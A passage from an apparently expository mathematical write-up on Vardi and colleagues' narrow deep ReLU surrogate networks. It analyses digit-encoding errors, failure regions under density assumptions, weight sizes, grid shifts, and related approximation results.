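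Eight neurons per layer are enough to compute one neuron of the target network. One holds the packed input, one holds the running value, two hold the totals, and four evaluate the triangle function at the two points. Two more neurons per layer keep the packed input for the next neuron and collect the packed output, for a total of ten per layer.

The full construction differs from the example in two details. It first adds $A$ to every coordinate so that no input is negative, and adjusts the first layer's biases to compensate. The encoder also divides each coordinate by its range $2A$ before taking digits, then multiplies the result by $2A$. The target's final layer has a single neuron without a ReLU, so the surrogate outputs the difference of the two totals, plus the bias, after rescaling.

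The surrogate reads one block of $c$ digits for each weight of the target. The target has at most about $n^2L$ weights, so the surrogate's depth is of order $n^2Lc$. We still need to find how large $c$ must be.

### Counting the digits

The surrogate makes small errors when it rounds inputs, weights, biases and intermediate results. Later layers can magnify them. Let $e_\ell$ be the largest error in any neuron after layer $\ell$. For every layer after the first,

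$$e_\ell\le nB\,e_{\ell-1}+n\,2^{-c_0}(2nB)^{\ell-1}A\sqrt d+2\cdot2^{-c_0}.$$

The first term is the error from earlier layers. A neuron sums at most $n$ inputs, each with a weight of size at most $B$, so it can multiply an existing error by at most $nB$. The second term comes from rounding the weights. Each weight is off by at most $2^{-c_0}$ and multiplies a value of at most $(2nB)^{\ell-1}A\sqrt d$, a bound that comes from a rough estimate of how fast values can grow. The last term covers the rounded bias and the dropped digits.

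The solution to this recursion is the bound

$$e_\ell\le\frac{(5nB)^\ell A\sqrt d}{2^{c_0}}.$$

In the first layer, rounding the inputs adds at most $2dAB/2^{c_0}$ to the error, rounding the weights adds at most $dA/2^{c_0}$, and the remaining roundings add at most $2/2^{c_0}$. These total at most $5dAB/2^{c_0}$, which is within the bound because $d\le n$. If the bound holds after layer $\ell-1$, the three terms of the recursion are at most one fifth, one fifth and two fifths of the bound for layer $\ell$, so it holds there too.

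The final error is at most $\varepsilon$ if

$$c_0\ge L\log_2(5nB)+\log_2(A\sqrt d/\varepsilon).$$

The number of digits grows in proportion to $L$ because each layer can multiply the error by $5nB$, and cancelling that takes another $\log_2(5nB)$ digits. Vardi and colleagues use the simpler and larger value $c_0=2L\log(5ABnd/\varepsilon)$. The block length is

$$c=2c_0+\log(2Ad)+L\log((n+1)B),$$

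where $2c_0$ makes room for products of rounded numbers and the other terms for the growth of values from layer to layer. So $c$ is also of order $L\log(ABn/\varepsilon)$, and the depth $n^2Lc$ has the factor $L^2$ stated in the theorem.

The hidden constants are large. A target with $d=100$, $n=1{,}000$, $L=10$ and $A=B=1$ has about 8.1 million parameters. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the recursion requires $c_0=133$ digits, which gives blocks of $c=374$. At up to four layers per digit, the surrogate has about 12 billion layers. Each layer has width 10 and 110 parameters, for a total of about 1.3 trillion parameters. The choice of $c_0$ in the proof would roughly triple both the layer and parameter counts.

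A real network may magnify errors much less than the estimate allows. The surrogate's parameter count has an extra factor of $L$ compared with the target's. Vardi and colleagues expect that this factor can shrink or disappear when the target and its intermediate computations have small Lipschitz constants, but they leave a proof to future work. If errors and values stayed roughly constant from layer to layer, the number of digits would not have to grow in proportion to $L$.

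### Why some inputs must fail

If the encoder rounds every coordinate correctly, the error analysis holds with certainty. The later layers act only on whole numbers. For a whole number $y$, the points $y+\frac14$ and $y+\frac12$ both lie between $y$ and $y+1$, so the slope test never straddles a point where a digit changes.

The encoder has to round every real number in the range. At $\frac12$, for example, the first three binary digits change from 011 to 100, so the correct output jumps from 3 to 4. As in Park and colleagues' construction, a continuous network cannot reproduce the jump and is wrong on a short interval. *Deep Network Approximation Characterized by Number of Neurons* (2019) has the same problem with piecewise constant functions and calls the set of such intervals the "trifling region". For networks that approximate a given function, the follow-up *Deep Network Approximation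 for Smooth Functions* (2020) corrects the values there by shifting the input and taking a median.

The steeper the encoder, the shorter the intervals can be. If its Lipschitz constant is $K$, the encoder needs a length of at least $1/K$ to climb from one whole number to the next. There are $2^{c_0}-1$ digit changes strictly between 0 and 1, so the encoder is wrong on a total length of at least $(2^{c_0}-1)/K$. A larger $K$ can make this length as small as desired, but never zero.

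Packing creates its own obstacle, which Vardi and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose the target takes two inputs and returns both unchanged. Any surrogate that first packs the inputs into one number, and computes everything else from that number, is wrong by at least $A$ on some input.

To prove it, take a point $p$ on the circle of radius $A$ around the origin, and subtract the code of the opposite point $-p$ from the code of $p$. As $p$ moves halfway round the circle, this difference changes continuously and ends with the opposite sign, so it is zero for some $p$. There, $p$ and $-p$ have the same code, and the surrogate gives them the same output. The correct outputs are $2A$ apart, so the surrogate is off by at least $A$ at one of the two points. This target is very simple, and the argument applies to every continuous way of packing, however many digits it keeps.

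### How much of the range fails

Vardi and colleagues' encoder tests the slope at two points just to the right of the input. Scale a coordinate so that it runs from 0 to 1, and let $\delta_1=\delta/d$ be the probability of failure allowed for it under the uniform distribution. With

$$s=\frac{\delta_1}{2^{c_0+2}},$$

the encoder computes the $k$-th digit of $x$ as

$$\frac{1}{2^k s}\,\sigma\big(f^k(x+s)-f^k(x+2s)\big).$$

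This is correct unless a digit changes between $x$ and $x+2s$. The first $c_0$ digits change at multiples of $2^{-c_0}$, and there are $2^{c_0}$ of these in the range if we count its upper end. Each has a failing interval of length $2s$ just below it, so the failing length per coordinate is

$$2^{c_0}\cdot2s=\frac{\delta_1}{2}.$$

The probability that at least one of the $d$ coordinates fails is at most $\delta/2$, within the allowed $\delta$. For other distributions, Vardi and colleagues use the same construction with a smaller $\delta$ that depends on $\beta$.

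About half of the failing length does no harm. If $x$ is less than $s$ below a digit change, both test points are already past the change, and the encoder outputs the next whole number up. The code is then off by one unit in the last digit, but it represents a value less than $s$ from $x$, which is closer than correct rounding usually comes. The upper end of the range is an exception, because the triangle function is zero beyond 1 and every digit of a coordinate at 1 therefore comes out as 0. In the original cube, this turns a coordinate of exactly $A$ into $-A$. If pixels run from $-A$ for black to $A$ for white, a fully white pixel becomes black. Choosing a slightly larger $A$ avoids this.

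### An input near one half

The harmful part of each failing interval lies between $2s$ and $s$ below a digit change, where the change falls between the two test points. Vardi and colleagues give formulas that determine what the surrogate does there, but they do not work it out.

Take $x=\frac12-1.5s$. The test points are

$$x+s=\tfrac12-\tfrac s2\qquad\text{and}\qquad x+2s=\tfrac12+\tfrac s2,$$

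which lie at equal distances on either side of $\frac12$. Every chain $f^k$ is symmetric about $\frac12$, so it has the same value at both points. The difference is zero for every $k$, and every digit comes out as 0. With $c_0=3$ and $\delta_1=0.01$, for instance, $s$ is 0.0003125 and $x$ is 0.49953125. The correct digits are 011, which stand for 0.375, but the encoder produces 000.

Near this point, the encoder's output dips before rising to the next whole number. Over an interval of length $s$, it falls from $2^{c_0-1}-1$ to 0 and then rises to $2^{c_0-1}$. Where only less significant digits change, the dip is shallower because the digits to their left stay the same. There is no dip where only the last digit changes.

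The scaled value $\frac12$ corresponds to 0 in the original cube, so a coordinate just below 0 turns into $-A$. The code 000 is a valid whole number, so all later layers work as intended. If the other coordinates are encoded correctly, the surrogate's output is within $\varepsilon$ of the target's output at the input with this coordinate replaced by $-A$. That output lies in the target's normal range, so clipping does not affect it, and the mistake cannot be detected from the output's size.

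### How one coordinate spoils another

With two or more coordinates, a mistake in one can also corrupt the digits of another. Return to three digits per coordinate and blocks of length three, and take

$$x_1=\tfrac38-1.25s,\qquad x_2=0.2.$$

The correct codes are 010 and 001, or 2 and 1, and the correct packed number is $8\times2+1=17$.

The first two digits of $x_1$ do not change near $\frac38$, so the encoder gets them right. For the third digit, one test point lies $s/4$ before $\frac38$ and the other $3s/4$ after it. The chain $f^3$ has a peak of height 1 at $\frac38$ and slopes of 8 and −8, so its values at the two points are $1-2s$ and $1-6s$. They differ by $4s$, and dividing by $8s$ gives a digit of $\frac12$.

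The code of $x_1$ is therefore 2.5. In one dimension this would be a reasonable value, since it lies between the two neighbouring codes. When the encoder packs the coordinates, it multiplies the code by 8, and the stray half becomes 4. The packed number is

$$8\times2.5+1=21,$$

or 010101 in binary. The later layers read 2 for the first coordinate, which is correct, and 5 for the second. So the surrogate takes the second coordinate to be 0.625 instead of 0.125, although $x_2=0.2$ is nowhere near a digit change.

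The effect is much larger in the full construction, where blocks are longer than the inputs need and the encoder multiplies each code by $2A$ before packing. When the product ends in a half, as happens for $A=1$ if the last digit comes out as $\frac14$, the shift by $c$ places turns this half into the leading digit of the neighbouring block. The neighbouring coordinate then appears to be about $2^{c-c_0-1}$, which is $2^{240}$ in the example with 374-digit blocks, although the shifted coordinates all lie between 0 and 2. Further arithmetic can make the numbers overflow their blocks and corrupt more blocks. The output can then be enormous, so clipping is necessary to obtain a small average error.

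### Fewer neurons per layer, or more outputs

The encoder is the only part of the surrogate whose width depends on $d$. It extracts digits from all coordinates in parallel, using five neurons for each. Vardi and colleagues also give an encoder that handles the coordinates one at a time, which reduces the surrogate's width to $\max\{d+2,10\}$. When $d\ge8$, this is within two neurons of the minimum width for $L^p$ approximation.

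The encoder has almost no spare neurons to store the first coordinate's digits, so it adds them to the second coordinate, which is below 1 after scaling. The digits then form the whole-number part of the sum and the second coordinate forms the fractional part, and the network separates them later. To save width, the encoder also restarts the chain of triangle functions for each digit, so extracting $c_0$ digits takes on the order of $c_0^2$ layers instead of $c_0$.

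The upper bound on the number of parameters rises to $O(dn^2L^2\log^2(ABn/\varepsilon))$. The extra factor of $d$ disappears if $n\ge d^{1.5}$, or if we count only nonzero weights. Vardi and colleagues conjecture that an even narrower surrogate of this kind would need more parameters, by a factor polynomial in both $n$ and the target's Lipschitz constant.

For a target with several outputs, the surrogate computes the last layer once for each output, in parallel, from the same packed number. Its width grows by a factor proportional to the number of outputs, and its depth stays the same.

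### The size of the weights

The surrogate has few neurons per layer, but some of its weights are huge. In the detailed version of the theorem, Vardi and colleagues bound them by

$$O\!\left(\frac{2^{6nL}\,d^2nAB\,\beta(2A)^d}{\varepsilon\delta}\right).$$

This bound does not follow from the proof. Write $X=5ABnd/\varepsilon$. The proof correctly finds that the layers after the encoder have weights of order at most $2^{nc}$, and that this is at most $2^{6nL\log X}$. It then replaces this expression by $2^{6nL}$ times $X$, up to a constant. But $2^{\log X}=X$, so

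$$2^{6nL\log X}=X^{6nL}.$$

The proof makes the same mistake for the encoder. With both steps corrected, and for $\varepsilon\le1$, the argument gives the bound

$$O\!\left(\frac{X^{6nL}\,d\,\beta(2A)^d}{\delta}\right).$$

For the target with $n=1{,}000$ and $L=10$ above, $X$ is 50 million, so the factor $2^{6nL}$ is $2^{60{,}000}$, while $X^{6nL}$ is about $2^{1{,}534{,}500}$. The construction contains weights well above the stated bound. It multiplies by $2^{nc+1}$ to read the first digit of a packed number with $nc$ digits, and this factor is $2^{374{,}001}$ even with the shorter blocks of 374 digits. The mistake remains in the version of the paper published in the proceedings of the 2022 Conference on Learning Theory. It does not affect the width, depth or parameter count in the main theorem, because these do not depend on the size of the weights.

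The network needs large weights because it has to compute steep functions. A function that outputs the $i$-th binary digit of its input needs a Lipschitz constant of about $2^i$, and in the example the packed number has up to 374,000 binary digits. A single neuron has to hold all of them without error, while a standard double-precision number holds 53. The surrogate therefore exists mathematically but could not run in ordinary computer arithmetic.

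Vardi and colleagues show that a deeper surrogate can avoid large weights. Let $C$ be the largest weight and $L'$ the depth of the original surrogate. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so dividing the weights of every layer by $C$, and the biases of layer $i$ by $C^i$, divides the final output by $C^{L'}$. About $L'\log_2C$ extra layers at the end restore the output by doubling it repeatedly.

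The result is a surrogate with the same width and the same output on every input. All its weights are at most 2, and its depth and number of parameters are

$$O\!\left(n^3L^3\log^2\!\Big(\frac{ABn\beta}{\varepsilon\delta}\Big)\right).$$

In this version, the size of the network does depend on $\beta$ and $\delta$, but only logarithmically. In the example, the number of layers rises from 12 billion to about 4.5 quadrillion.

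The mistake in the weight bound does not harm this corollary, because its proof needs only the logarithm of $C$. The corrected bound gives

$$\log C=O\!\left(nL\log X+\log\frac{d\beta}{\delta}+d\log(2A)\right).$$

Since $\beta$ is only an upper bound on the density, we can take it to be at least 1. With $d\le n$, the expression is then $O\big(nL\log(ABn\beta/(\varepsilon\delta))\big)$, as the corollary uses. The incorrect bound omitted a logarithmic factor, but the corollary's proof already allowed for one.

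The surrogate with small weights is just as steep as the original, because it computes the same function. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) proves a related result. If we measure a network's size by a certain norm of its weights, the size needed to compute a chain of triangle functions must grow exponentially with the chain's length, whatever the network's depth. The surrogate with small weights also takes no less memory. Each weight of the original surrogate takes up to about $nL$ bits, ignoring logarithmic factors, and Vardi and colleagues note that using smaller weights seems only to spread the same total number of bits over more weights.

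## What the density bound does, and data that violate it

The encoder, which rounds each input coordinate and packs the digits into one number, is the only part of the surrogate that can fail. Vardi and colleagues first bound the volume of the region where it fails, then use the density bound to turn that volume into a probability. Only this short second step of their proof depends on the data distribution.

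### From volume to probability

Let $F$ be the set of inputs on which the encoder gets at least one coordinate wrong. Every input where the two networks differ by more than $\varepsilon$ lies in $F$. Suppose the builder designs the encoder to fail with probability at most $\delta'$ under the uniform distribution. The cube has volume $(2A)^d$, so $F$ has volume at most $\delta'(2A)^d$. If the data have density at most $\beta$, then

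$$\Pr(x\in F)\le\beta\cdot\mathrm{vol}(F)\le\delta'\kappa,\qquad \kappa=\beta(2A)^d.$$

The density ratio $\kappa$ is the ratio of the ceiling $\beta$ to the density of the uniform distribution, $1/(2A)^d$. It is never below 1, because a density that stayed below the uniform one everywhere could not integrate to 1. Setting $\delta'=\delta/\kappa$ keeps the failure probability on the data below $\delta$.

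In the earlier one-dimensional example, 90% of the data lie in an interval of length 0.01, and $\beta=90$. The range $[-1,1]$ has length 2, so $\kappa=180$. For a failure rate of 1% on these data, the encoder must fail on at most 1/18,000 of the range.

The encoder does this by moving its two test points closer to the input. Their spacing $s=\delta'/(d\,2^{c_0+2})$ shrinks by the factor $\kappa$, and because the encoder divides by $s$, its weights grow by the same factor. The number of neurons and layers stays the same. We can measure this growth in bits, as $\log_2\kappa$, where each bit doubles the encoder's weights.

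In high dimensions, $\kappa$ can look alarmingly large. Suppose the inputs are 28 by 28 pixel images, so $d=784$, with $A=1$, and the coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. (Such a Gaussian leaves the cube with probability about $10^{-20}$, which we can ignore.) Each coordinate has a peak density of 3.99, about eight times the uniform density of $\frac12$. These ratios multiply across coordinates, so $\kappa$ is about $8^{784}$, and $\log_2 \kappa$ is about 2,349 bits.

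The rest of the construction has even larger weights, however. For a target with 784 inputs, width 1,000, depth 10, weights of at most 1 and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the encoder's largest weight is about $2^{298,000}$ before we account for the density, and the later layers multiply by about $2^{381,000}$. The density adds 2,349 bits to the encoder's largest weight, which is still smaller than the weights in the later layers. The density therefore changes neither the largest weight in the network nor the depth of the version with weights of at most 2, because that depth depends on the logarithm of the largest weight. In general, the depth of that version depends on $\beta$ only through logarithms.

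### One surrogate for every distribution under the ceiling

The builder needs to know only $\beta$ about the data. The same surrogate works for every distribution on the cube whose density stays below $\beta$.

For a guarantee this broad, the factor $\kappa$ is unavoidable. Suppose a surrogate differs from the target by more than $\varepsilon$ on a region of volume $v$, with $\beta v\le1$. Consider the distribution with density $\beta$ on that region and the remaining probability, $1-\beta v$, spread evenly over the rest of the cube. Its density outside the region is

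$$\frac{1-\beta v}{(2A)^d-v}\le\beta,$$

because $\kappa\ge1$. This distribution obeys the ceiling, and the surrogate fails on it with probability exactly $\beta v$. If $\beta v$ exceeds 1, a distribution under the ceiling can sit entirely inside the region, and the surrogate always fails. A surrogate therefore serves the whole class exactly when it fails on a volume of at most $\delta/\beta$.

The encoder's steepness must grow too. An encoder with Lipschitz constant $K$ is wrong on at least a fraction $(2^{c_0}-1)/K$ of a coordinate's range, as we saw earlier. The worst distribution under the ceiling multiplies this by $\kappa$, so an encoder that gets its digits right with probability $1-\delta$ for the whole class needs

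$$K\ge\frac{\kappa\,(2^{c_0}-1)}{\delta}.$$

Without a bound on the density, the class contains every distribution that has a density. If the surrogate and the target differ by more than $\varepsilon$ at some point, the class includes a distribution concentrated so close to that point that the surrogate always fails. A single surrogate for the whole class must therefore approximate the target uniformly, to within $\varepsilon$ everywhere on the cube.

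### One coordinate at a time

$F$ is a union of slabs. Each slab restricts one coordinate to a short interval and leaves the others free, so it also passes through regions where data are rare. The volume step does not use this structure. It allows $F$ to have any shape, including a small ball at the densest point of the data.

This shape allows a much weaker assumption. Vardi and colleagues do not state the following result, but the proof is short. Suppose that each coordinate, taken alone, has a density of at most $m$. The encoder fails on at most a fraction $\delta'/(2d)$ of each coordinate's range, which is a length of at most $A\delta'/d$. A given coordinate therefore lands in its failing intervals with probability at most $mA\delta'/d$. Adding up the $d$ coordinates gives

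$$\Pr(x\in F)\le mA\delta'=\frac{\kappa_1\delta'}{2},\qquad \kappa_1=2Am.$$

Setting $\delta'=\delta/\kappa_1$ is enough. The coordinates can depend on each other in any way and need not have a joint density. If they do have a joint density bounded by $\beta$, integrating it over the other $d-1$ coordinates gives $m\le\beta(2A)^{d-1}$, so $\kappa_1\le\kappa$.

For $d=784$ and $A=1$, the two bounds compare as follows.

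| Distribution | Extra bits, joint density | Extra bits, one coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| uniform on the cube | 0 | 0 |
| uniform on a cube with half the side | 784 | 1 |
| independent Gaussians, standard deviation 0.1 | 2,349 | 3.0 |
| uniform on the ball of radius 1 | 2,954 | 4.5 |
| all coordinates equal, and uniform on $[-1,1]$ | no finite bound | 0 |

The distribution in the last row lies on a line through the cube. A line has no volume in two or more dimensions, so no joint density exists and the original theorem does not apply. But each coordinate alone is uniform, so the encoder fails no more often than on uniform data.

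Many curved surfaces behave in the same way. For example, each coordinate of a uniformly random point on a sphere in three dimensions is uniformly distributed, which follows from a theorem of Archimedes. The assumption fails for a flat surface perpendicular to an axis, because one coordinate is then constant. It also fails for images in which a corner pixel is black in every example.

Data close to a surface can have a joint density, but the upper bound on that density rises quickly as the data get closer to the surface. If the data fill a layer of thickness $h$ around a $p$-dimensional surface in $d$ dimensions, the volume of the layer is roughly proportional to $h^{d-p}$. Halving the thickness therefore raises the bound by a factor of about $2^{d-p}$, or $d-p$ bits. For a 20-dimensional surface in 784 dimensions, each halving adds about 764 bits.

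### Pixels and other stored numbers

Digital pictures violate both assumptions. An 8-bit pixel takes one of 256 values, so there are only $256^{784}$ possible 28-by-28-pixel pictures. This finite set has zero volume, and each individual pixel value can have positive probability.

Whether the encoder fails on such data depends on where the values lie relative to the digit changes. Suppose pixel value $j$ lies $j/255$ of the way across the range. The digits change at multiples of $2^{-c_0}$. The distance from $j/255$ up to the next multiple is at least $2^{-c_0}/255$, since $2^{c_0}j/255$ is either a whole number or at least $\frac1{255}$ below the next one. A failing interval has length $2^{-c_0}\delta'/(2d)$, which for $d=784$ is at most $2^{-c_0}/1568$, so no pixel value falls in one. As before, the encoder fails only on a fully white pixel, at the very top of the range. The original theorem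 does not cover these data, but the surrogate is within $\varepsilon$ of the target on every picture without a fully white pixel.

Shifting the values to the middle of their cells is more robust. Suppose value $j$ lies $j/256$ of the way across the range and the encoder reads eight digits. The digits then change at the pixel values. The failing intervals lie just below these points, so exact pixel values are safe, but a small downward rounding error would push a value into one. Adding $\frac1{512}$, half a cell, puts every value in the middle of a cell. With $s=2^{-11}$, each failing interval covers only the top quarter of a cell, so an input can be off by up to half a cell downwards or a quarter of a cell upwards without landing in one.

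Eight digits describe the pixel exactly, so the builder can fill the remaining places with zeros. The surrogate is then within $\varepsilon$ of the target on all $256^{784}$ pictures, whatever their probabilities, and the encoder's weights no longer depend on $\delta$.

*Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) leaves the same margin for inputs on a grid. Its encoder rounds each coordinate to the nearest multiple of $1/p$. It can fail only near the midpoints between consecutive multiples, and data on the grid are never near these midpoints, so the encoding succeeds with probability 1.

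A similar argument covers all inputs stored as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which are multiples of $2^{-149}$. Scaling from $[-1,1]$ to $[0,1]$ makes them multiples of $2^{-150}$. If $c_0\le150$ and $s=2^{-151}$, each failing interval lies strictly between two neighbouring multiples of $2^{-150}$, so it contains no stored input. The encoder is then correct on every stored input except those with a coordinate of exactly 1, and using a wider range removes this exception.

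For 32-bit inputs, $s$ never has to be smaller than $2^{-151}$, however concentrated the data are. In the Gaussian example with $c_0=135$ and $\delta=0.01$, the joint density bound gives a much smaller value, $s\approx2^{-2502}$. The surrogate's own arithmetic must still be exact.

Adding noise can also give the data a density. If we add independent uniform noise, one quantization step wide, to every 8-bit pixel, the data have a density with $\kappa=256^{784}$, or 6,272 bits, and $\kappa_1=256$, or 8 bits. The guarantee then applies to the noisy image, on which the target's output may differ from its output on the original.

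### Shifting the grid for any distribution

Neither assumption is necessary if the builder knows the distribution. The failing interval below a digit change $g$ runs from $g-2s$ up to, but not including, $g$. No point stays in this interval as $s$ shrinks to zero, so the interval's probability goes to zero under any fixed distribution. How small $s$ must be depends on the distribution, and no single positive $s$ is small enough for every distribution.

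A shift would let the construction of Vardi and colleagues work for every distribution on the cube with the weights of the uniform case, though they do not use one. Before reading the digits, we scale a coordinate to a value $u$ between 0 and 1 and add a number $t$ between 0 and $2^{-c_0}$, the length of one cell. The encoder's range should extend slightly beyond the data so that $u+t$ stays below 1.

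For a fixed $u$ and a uniformly random $t$, the position of $u+t$ within its cell is uniformly random. It falls in a failing interval with probability

$$\frac{2s}{2^{-c_0}}=\frac{\delta}{2d},$$

whatever $u$ is. Averaging over inputs from any distribution leaves this number unchanged, and adding up the $d$ coordinates gives an average failure probability of at most $\delta/2$. Some shift must therefore do at least as well as the average. By Markov's inequality, at least half of all shifts have a failure probability of at most $\delta$.

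The shift does not reduce accuracy either. The code represents a number in $(u+t-2^{-c_0},\, u+t]$. Since $t$ is between 0 and $2^{-c_0}$, this number is within $2^{-c_0}$ of $u$, as in the original construction. The error analysis still applies, and the shift changes only a few biases.

The guarantee has a different form from the original one, though. With a density bound, one surrogate works for the whole class, whereas with a shift, $t$ is chosen after the distribution is fixed. For each distribution fixed beforehand, a random $t$ succeeds with probability at least one half. But once $t$ is known, someone can choose a distribution that lies entirely in the failing slabs.

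If a coordinate takes only finitely many values, a shift can remove its failures. For example, language models receive text as tokens, short pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, and replace each token with a fixed list of numbers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each input coordinate takes at most 50,000 values. Each value fails for a fraction $\delta/(2d)$ of the shifts. If $\delta/d$ is below $1/25{,}000$, these fractions add up to less than 1, so some shift works for all the values. The builder can choose a separate shift for each coordinate. Vardi and colleagues' theorem does not cover language models, because they are not plain ReLU networks, but the encoding argument depends only on the list of possible values.

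### Rounding the inputs of a steep network

Correct encoding is enough only if rounding the input hardly changes the target's output. Vardi and colleagues ensure this by limiting the target's weights and keeping enough digits.

Vardi and Shamir had faced a harder version of the problem when they asked whether very large weights let constant-depth networks compute functions that networks with small weights cannot. Their target network has depth $k$, width polynomial in $d$ and weights of any size, so it can be arbitrarily steep. They build a network of depth $3k+3$ whose width and weights are polynomial in $d$. It approximates, in mean square, any function that the target approximates, as long as the function's values are not too large.

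Their method rounds each coordinate to one of polynomially many values. If the target is steep, a small change in its input could change its output completely. To rule this out for most inputs, they assume that the data have an almost-bounded conditional density. The conditional density of $x_i$ describes how $x_i$ varies once we know all the other coordinates. For every tolerance $\tau$ that is one over a polynomial in $d$, there must be a ceiling $M$, polynomial in $d$, such that

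$$\Pr\Big(\sup_t\,p(x_i=t\mid\text{the other coordinates})>M\Big)\le\tau$$

for every coordinate. In words, the other coordinates rarely determine $x_i$ too closely. They also assume that the data rarely leave a cube of polynomial size.

The proof changes one coordinate at a time from its original value to its rounded value.

1. With the other coordinates fixed, the target is a function of one number. Its graph consists of straight pieces, and because the depth is constant, their number $l$ is at most polynomial in $d$.
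2. Clipping keeps the output between $-H$ and $H$. A piece with slope above $\gamma$ can therefore have length at most $2H/\gamma$, and all such steep pieces together have length at most $2Hl/\gamma$.
3. Rounding to multiples of $1/p$ moves the coordinate by less than $1/p$. It can cross a steep piece only if it starts within $1/p$ of one. These starting points have total length at most $2Hl/\gamma+2l/p$.
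4. The conditional density is at most $M$ except with probability $\tau$, so the chance of starting there is at most $M(2Hl/\gamma+2l/p)+\tau$.
5. Otherwise the output changes by at most $\gamma/p$.

Choosing a large $\gamma$ and then a much larger $p$ makes both the probability and the change small. The target can be arbitrarily steep, but the argument limits how often this happens.

Bounding the density of each coordinate separately would not be enough, because the positions of the steep pieces depend on the other coordinates. For example, let $x_1$ be uniform on $[0,1]$ and $x_2=x_1-\eta$ for a tiny $\eta$. Let the target output 0 when $x_1-x_2\le\eta/2$ and 1 when $x_1-x_2\ge\eta$, with a straight ramp in between, so it outputs 1 on all the data. Each coordinate has density 1, so encoding is easy. But if the rounding step $1/p$ is much larger than $\eta$, both coordinates round to the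 same value on almost every input, and the output becomes 0. The bound on the conditional density rules out this example, because $x_2$ determines $x_1$ exactly.

Encoding the rounded inputs requires a weaker assumption. Vardi and Shamir show that, under their assumption, a coordinate lands in a given interval of length $\Delta$ with probability at most $M\Delta+\tau$. Their encoder uses only these single-coordinate probabilities, as in the argument with $\kappa_1$.

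Many standard distributions satisfy the conditional assumption, including Gaussians whose variance in every direction is at least one over a polynomial in $d$, and mixtures of such Gaussians. Adding such Gaussian noise to any distribution also makes it satisfy the assumption.

The uniform distribution on a ball shows why the definition allows exceptions. Near the ball's edge, the other coordinates can confine $x_i$ to an interval of length $2\cdot2^{-d/2}$, which makes its conditional density exponentially large, but such points are rare. For $d=784$, radius 1 and $\tau=0.01$, Vardi and Shamir's bound gives $M\approx99$.

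The discrete theorem does not require the data to have a density, because rounding does not move a point that is already on the grid. It gives the same depth, $3k+3$, for any distribution on a grid whose range and fineness are polynomial in $d$. It therefore allows data on a coarse grid, even though these are more concentrated than the continuous data in a tiny region that the density bound excludes. Data on a grid with spacing $2^{-d}$ fall under neither theorem, since they have no density and the grid is too fine for the discrete theorem.

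### Ties between coordinates

A different construction fails at other places and therefore needs a different assumption about the data. Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2023), in *How Many Neurons Does it Take to Approximate the Maximum?*, approximate the largest of $d$ numbers with a ReLU network of depth 3 and width $d(d+1)$. For positive inputs, their network computes

$$\sum_{i=1}^d\sigma\Big(x_i-\sum_{j\ne i}\sigma\big(\alpha(x_j-x_i)\big)\Big).$$

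Each term starts with one coordinate and subtracts a large penalty for every coordinate that exceeds it, so only the largest coordinate should survive. A smaller one can also survive if it is so close to the largest that the penalty is too small to remove it.

| Inputs | Correct maximum | Output, $\alpha=10$ | Output, $\alpha=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 and 0.59 | 0.6 | 1.09 | 0.6 |
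| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The network is exact whenever the ratio of any two coordinates differs from 1 by more than $1/\alpha$. Raising $\alpha$ shrinks the region of failure, so greater accuracy again requires larger weights but no extra neurons. For inputs uniform on $[0,R]^d$, weights of order $d^4R^2/\varepsilon$ keep the mean squared error below $\varepsilon$.

Safran and colleagues assume that near-ties between coordinates become improbable as the allowed gap shrinks, and that the largest coordinate has a finite mean square. Independent coordinates with the same bounded density and a finite second moment satisfy both assumptions. So does any vector whose largest coordinate has a finite mean square, once suitable continuous noise is added.

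Exact ties are a serious problem for this network, as the last row of the table shows. If two pixels tie for brightest, the network outputs twice the correct maximum, however large $\alpha$ is. Adding a different small amount to each coordinate helps because it breaks the tie, whereas adding the same amount to every coordinate leaves the two pixels equal. This fix is not in the paper, but it is easy to check.

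Suppose the pixel values are multiples of $\frac1{255}$ between 0 and 1. If we add $i\eta$ to coordinate $i$, with $d\eta\le\frac1{255}$, then any two coordinates differ by at least $\eta$, and the maximum changes by at most $d\eta$. With $d=784$, $\eta=10^{-6}$ and $\alpha=2\times10^6$, the network's output is within 0.0008 of the correct maximum on every picture.

### Data near a low-dimensional set

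The joint density bound weakens the guarantee for data that lie close to a surface. But such data are an advantage in theorems about approximating whole classes of functions, because a network built from small boxes needs boxes only where there are data.

In *Effective Minkowski Dimension of Deep Nonparametric Regression*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) consider it too strict to assume that real data lie exactly on a low-dimensional set. They instead count the boxes of side $r$ needed to cover all but a fraction $\tau$ of the data. If about $r^{-p}$ boxes are enough, the data have effective dimension $p$ at that resolution. This dimension can be much smaller than $d$ even when the data have a positive density everywhere.

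They illustrate this with a Gaussian whose standard deviation in direction $i$ is $e^{-i}$, so it shrinks quickly from one direction to the next. Their bound gives at most about 22,000 boxes of side 0.067, with probability of order 0.0002 outside them. The number of boxes is the same for 10 dimensions and for 784. More directions matter when the boxes are finer, so the effective dimension grows with the required accuracy.

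Their approximation theorem concerns functions with a degree of smoothness $q$ and values between $-1$ and 1. A ReLU network with about $(Rd)^p\varepsilon^{-p/q}$ nonzero parameters, up to a factor polynomial in $d$, has a mean squared error of at most

$$\varepsilon^2+4\tau,$$

where $R$ bounds the coordinates of the covered data. The network is accurate to within $\varepsilon$ on the boxes. Outside them it may be completely wrong, but both functions stay between $-1$ and 1, so the squared gap is at most 4.

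For the same Gaussian in 784 dimensions with $A=3$, the joint density ratio $\kappa$ is about 445,000 bits. Because the data hardly vary in most directions, $\kappa$ is huge and the effective dimension is low. The low dimension doesn't help Vardi and colleagues' surrogate, since its number of layers depends on the size of the target network and not on how many boxes the data occupy. With a suitable shift of the grid, the low dimension doesn't hurt the surrogate either.

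## Removing the exceptional inputs

A surrogate built on a single shifted grid fails on some inputs, whichever shift is chosen. Taking the median output of enough copies, each on a differently shifted grid, removes these failures. At every input in the cube, most copies are within $\varepsilon$ of the target, so the median is too. This guarantee doesn't depend on the data distribution. A surrogate can also match the target exactly, but the known constructions that do this for every target need depth exponential in the target's depth.

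### The median of several copies

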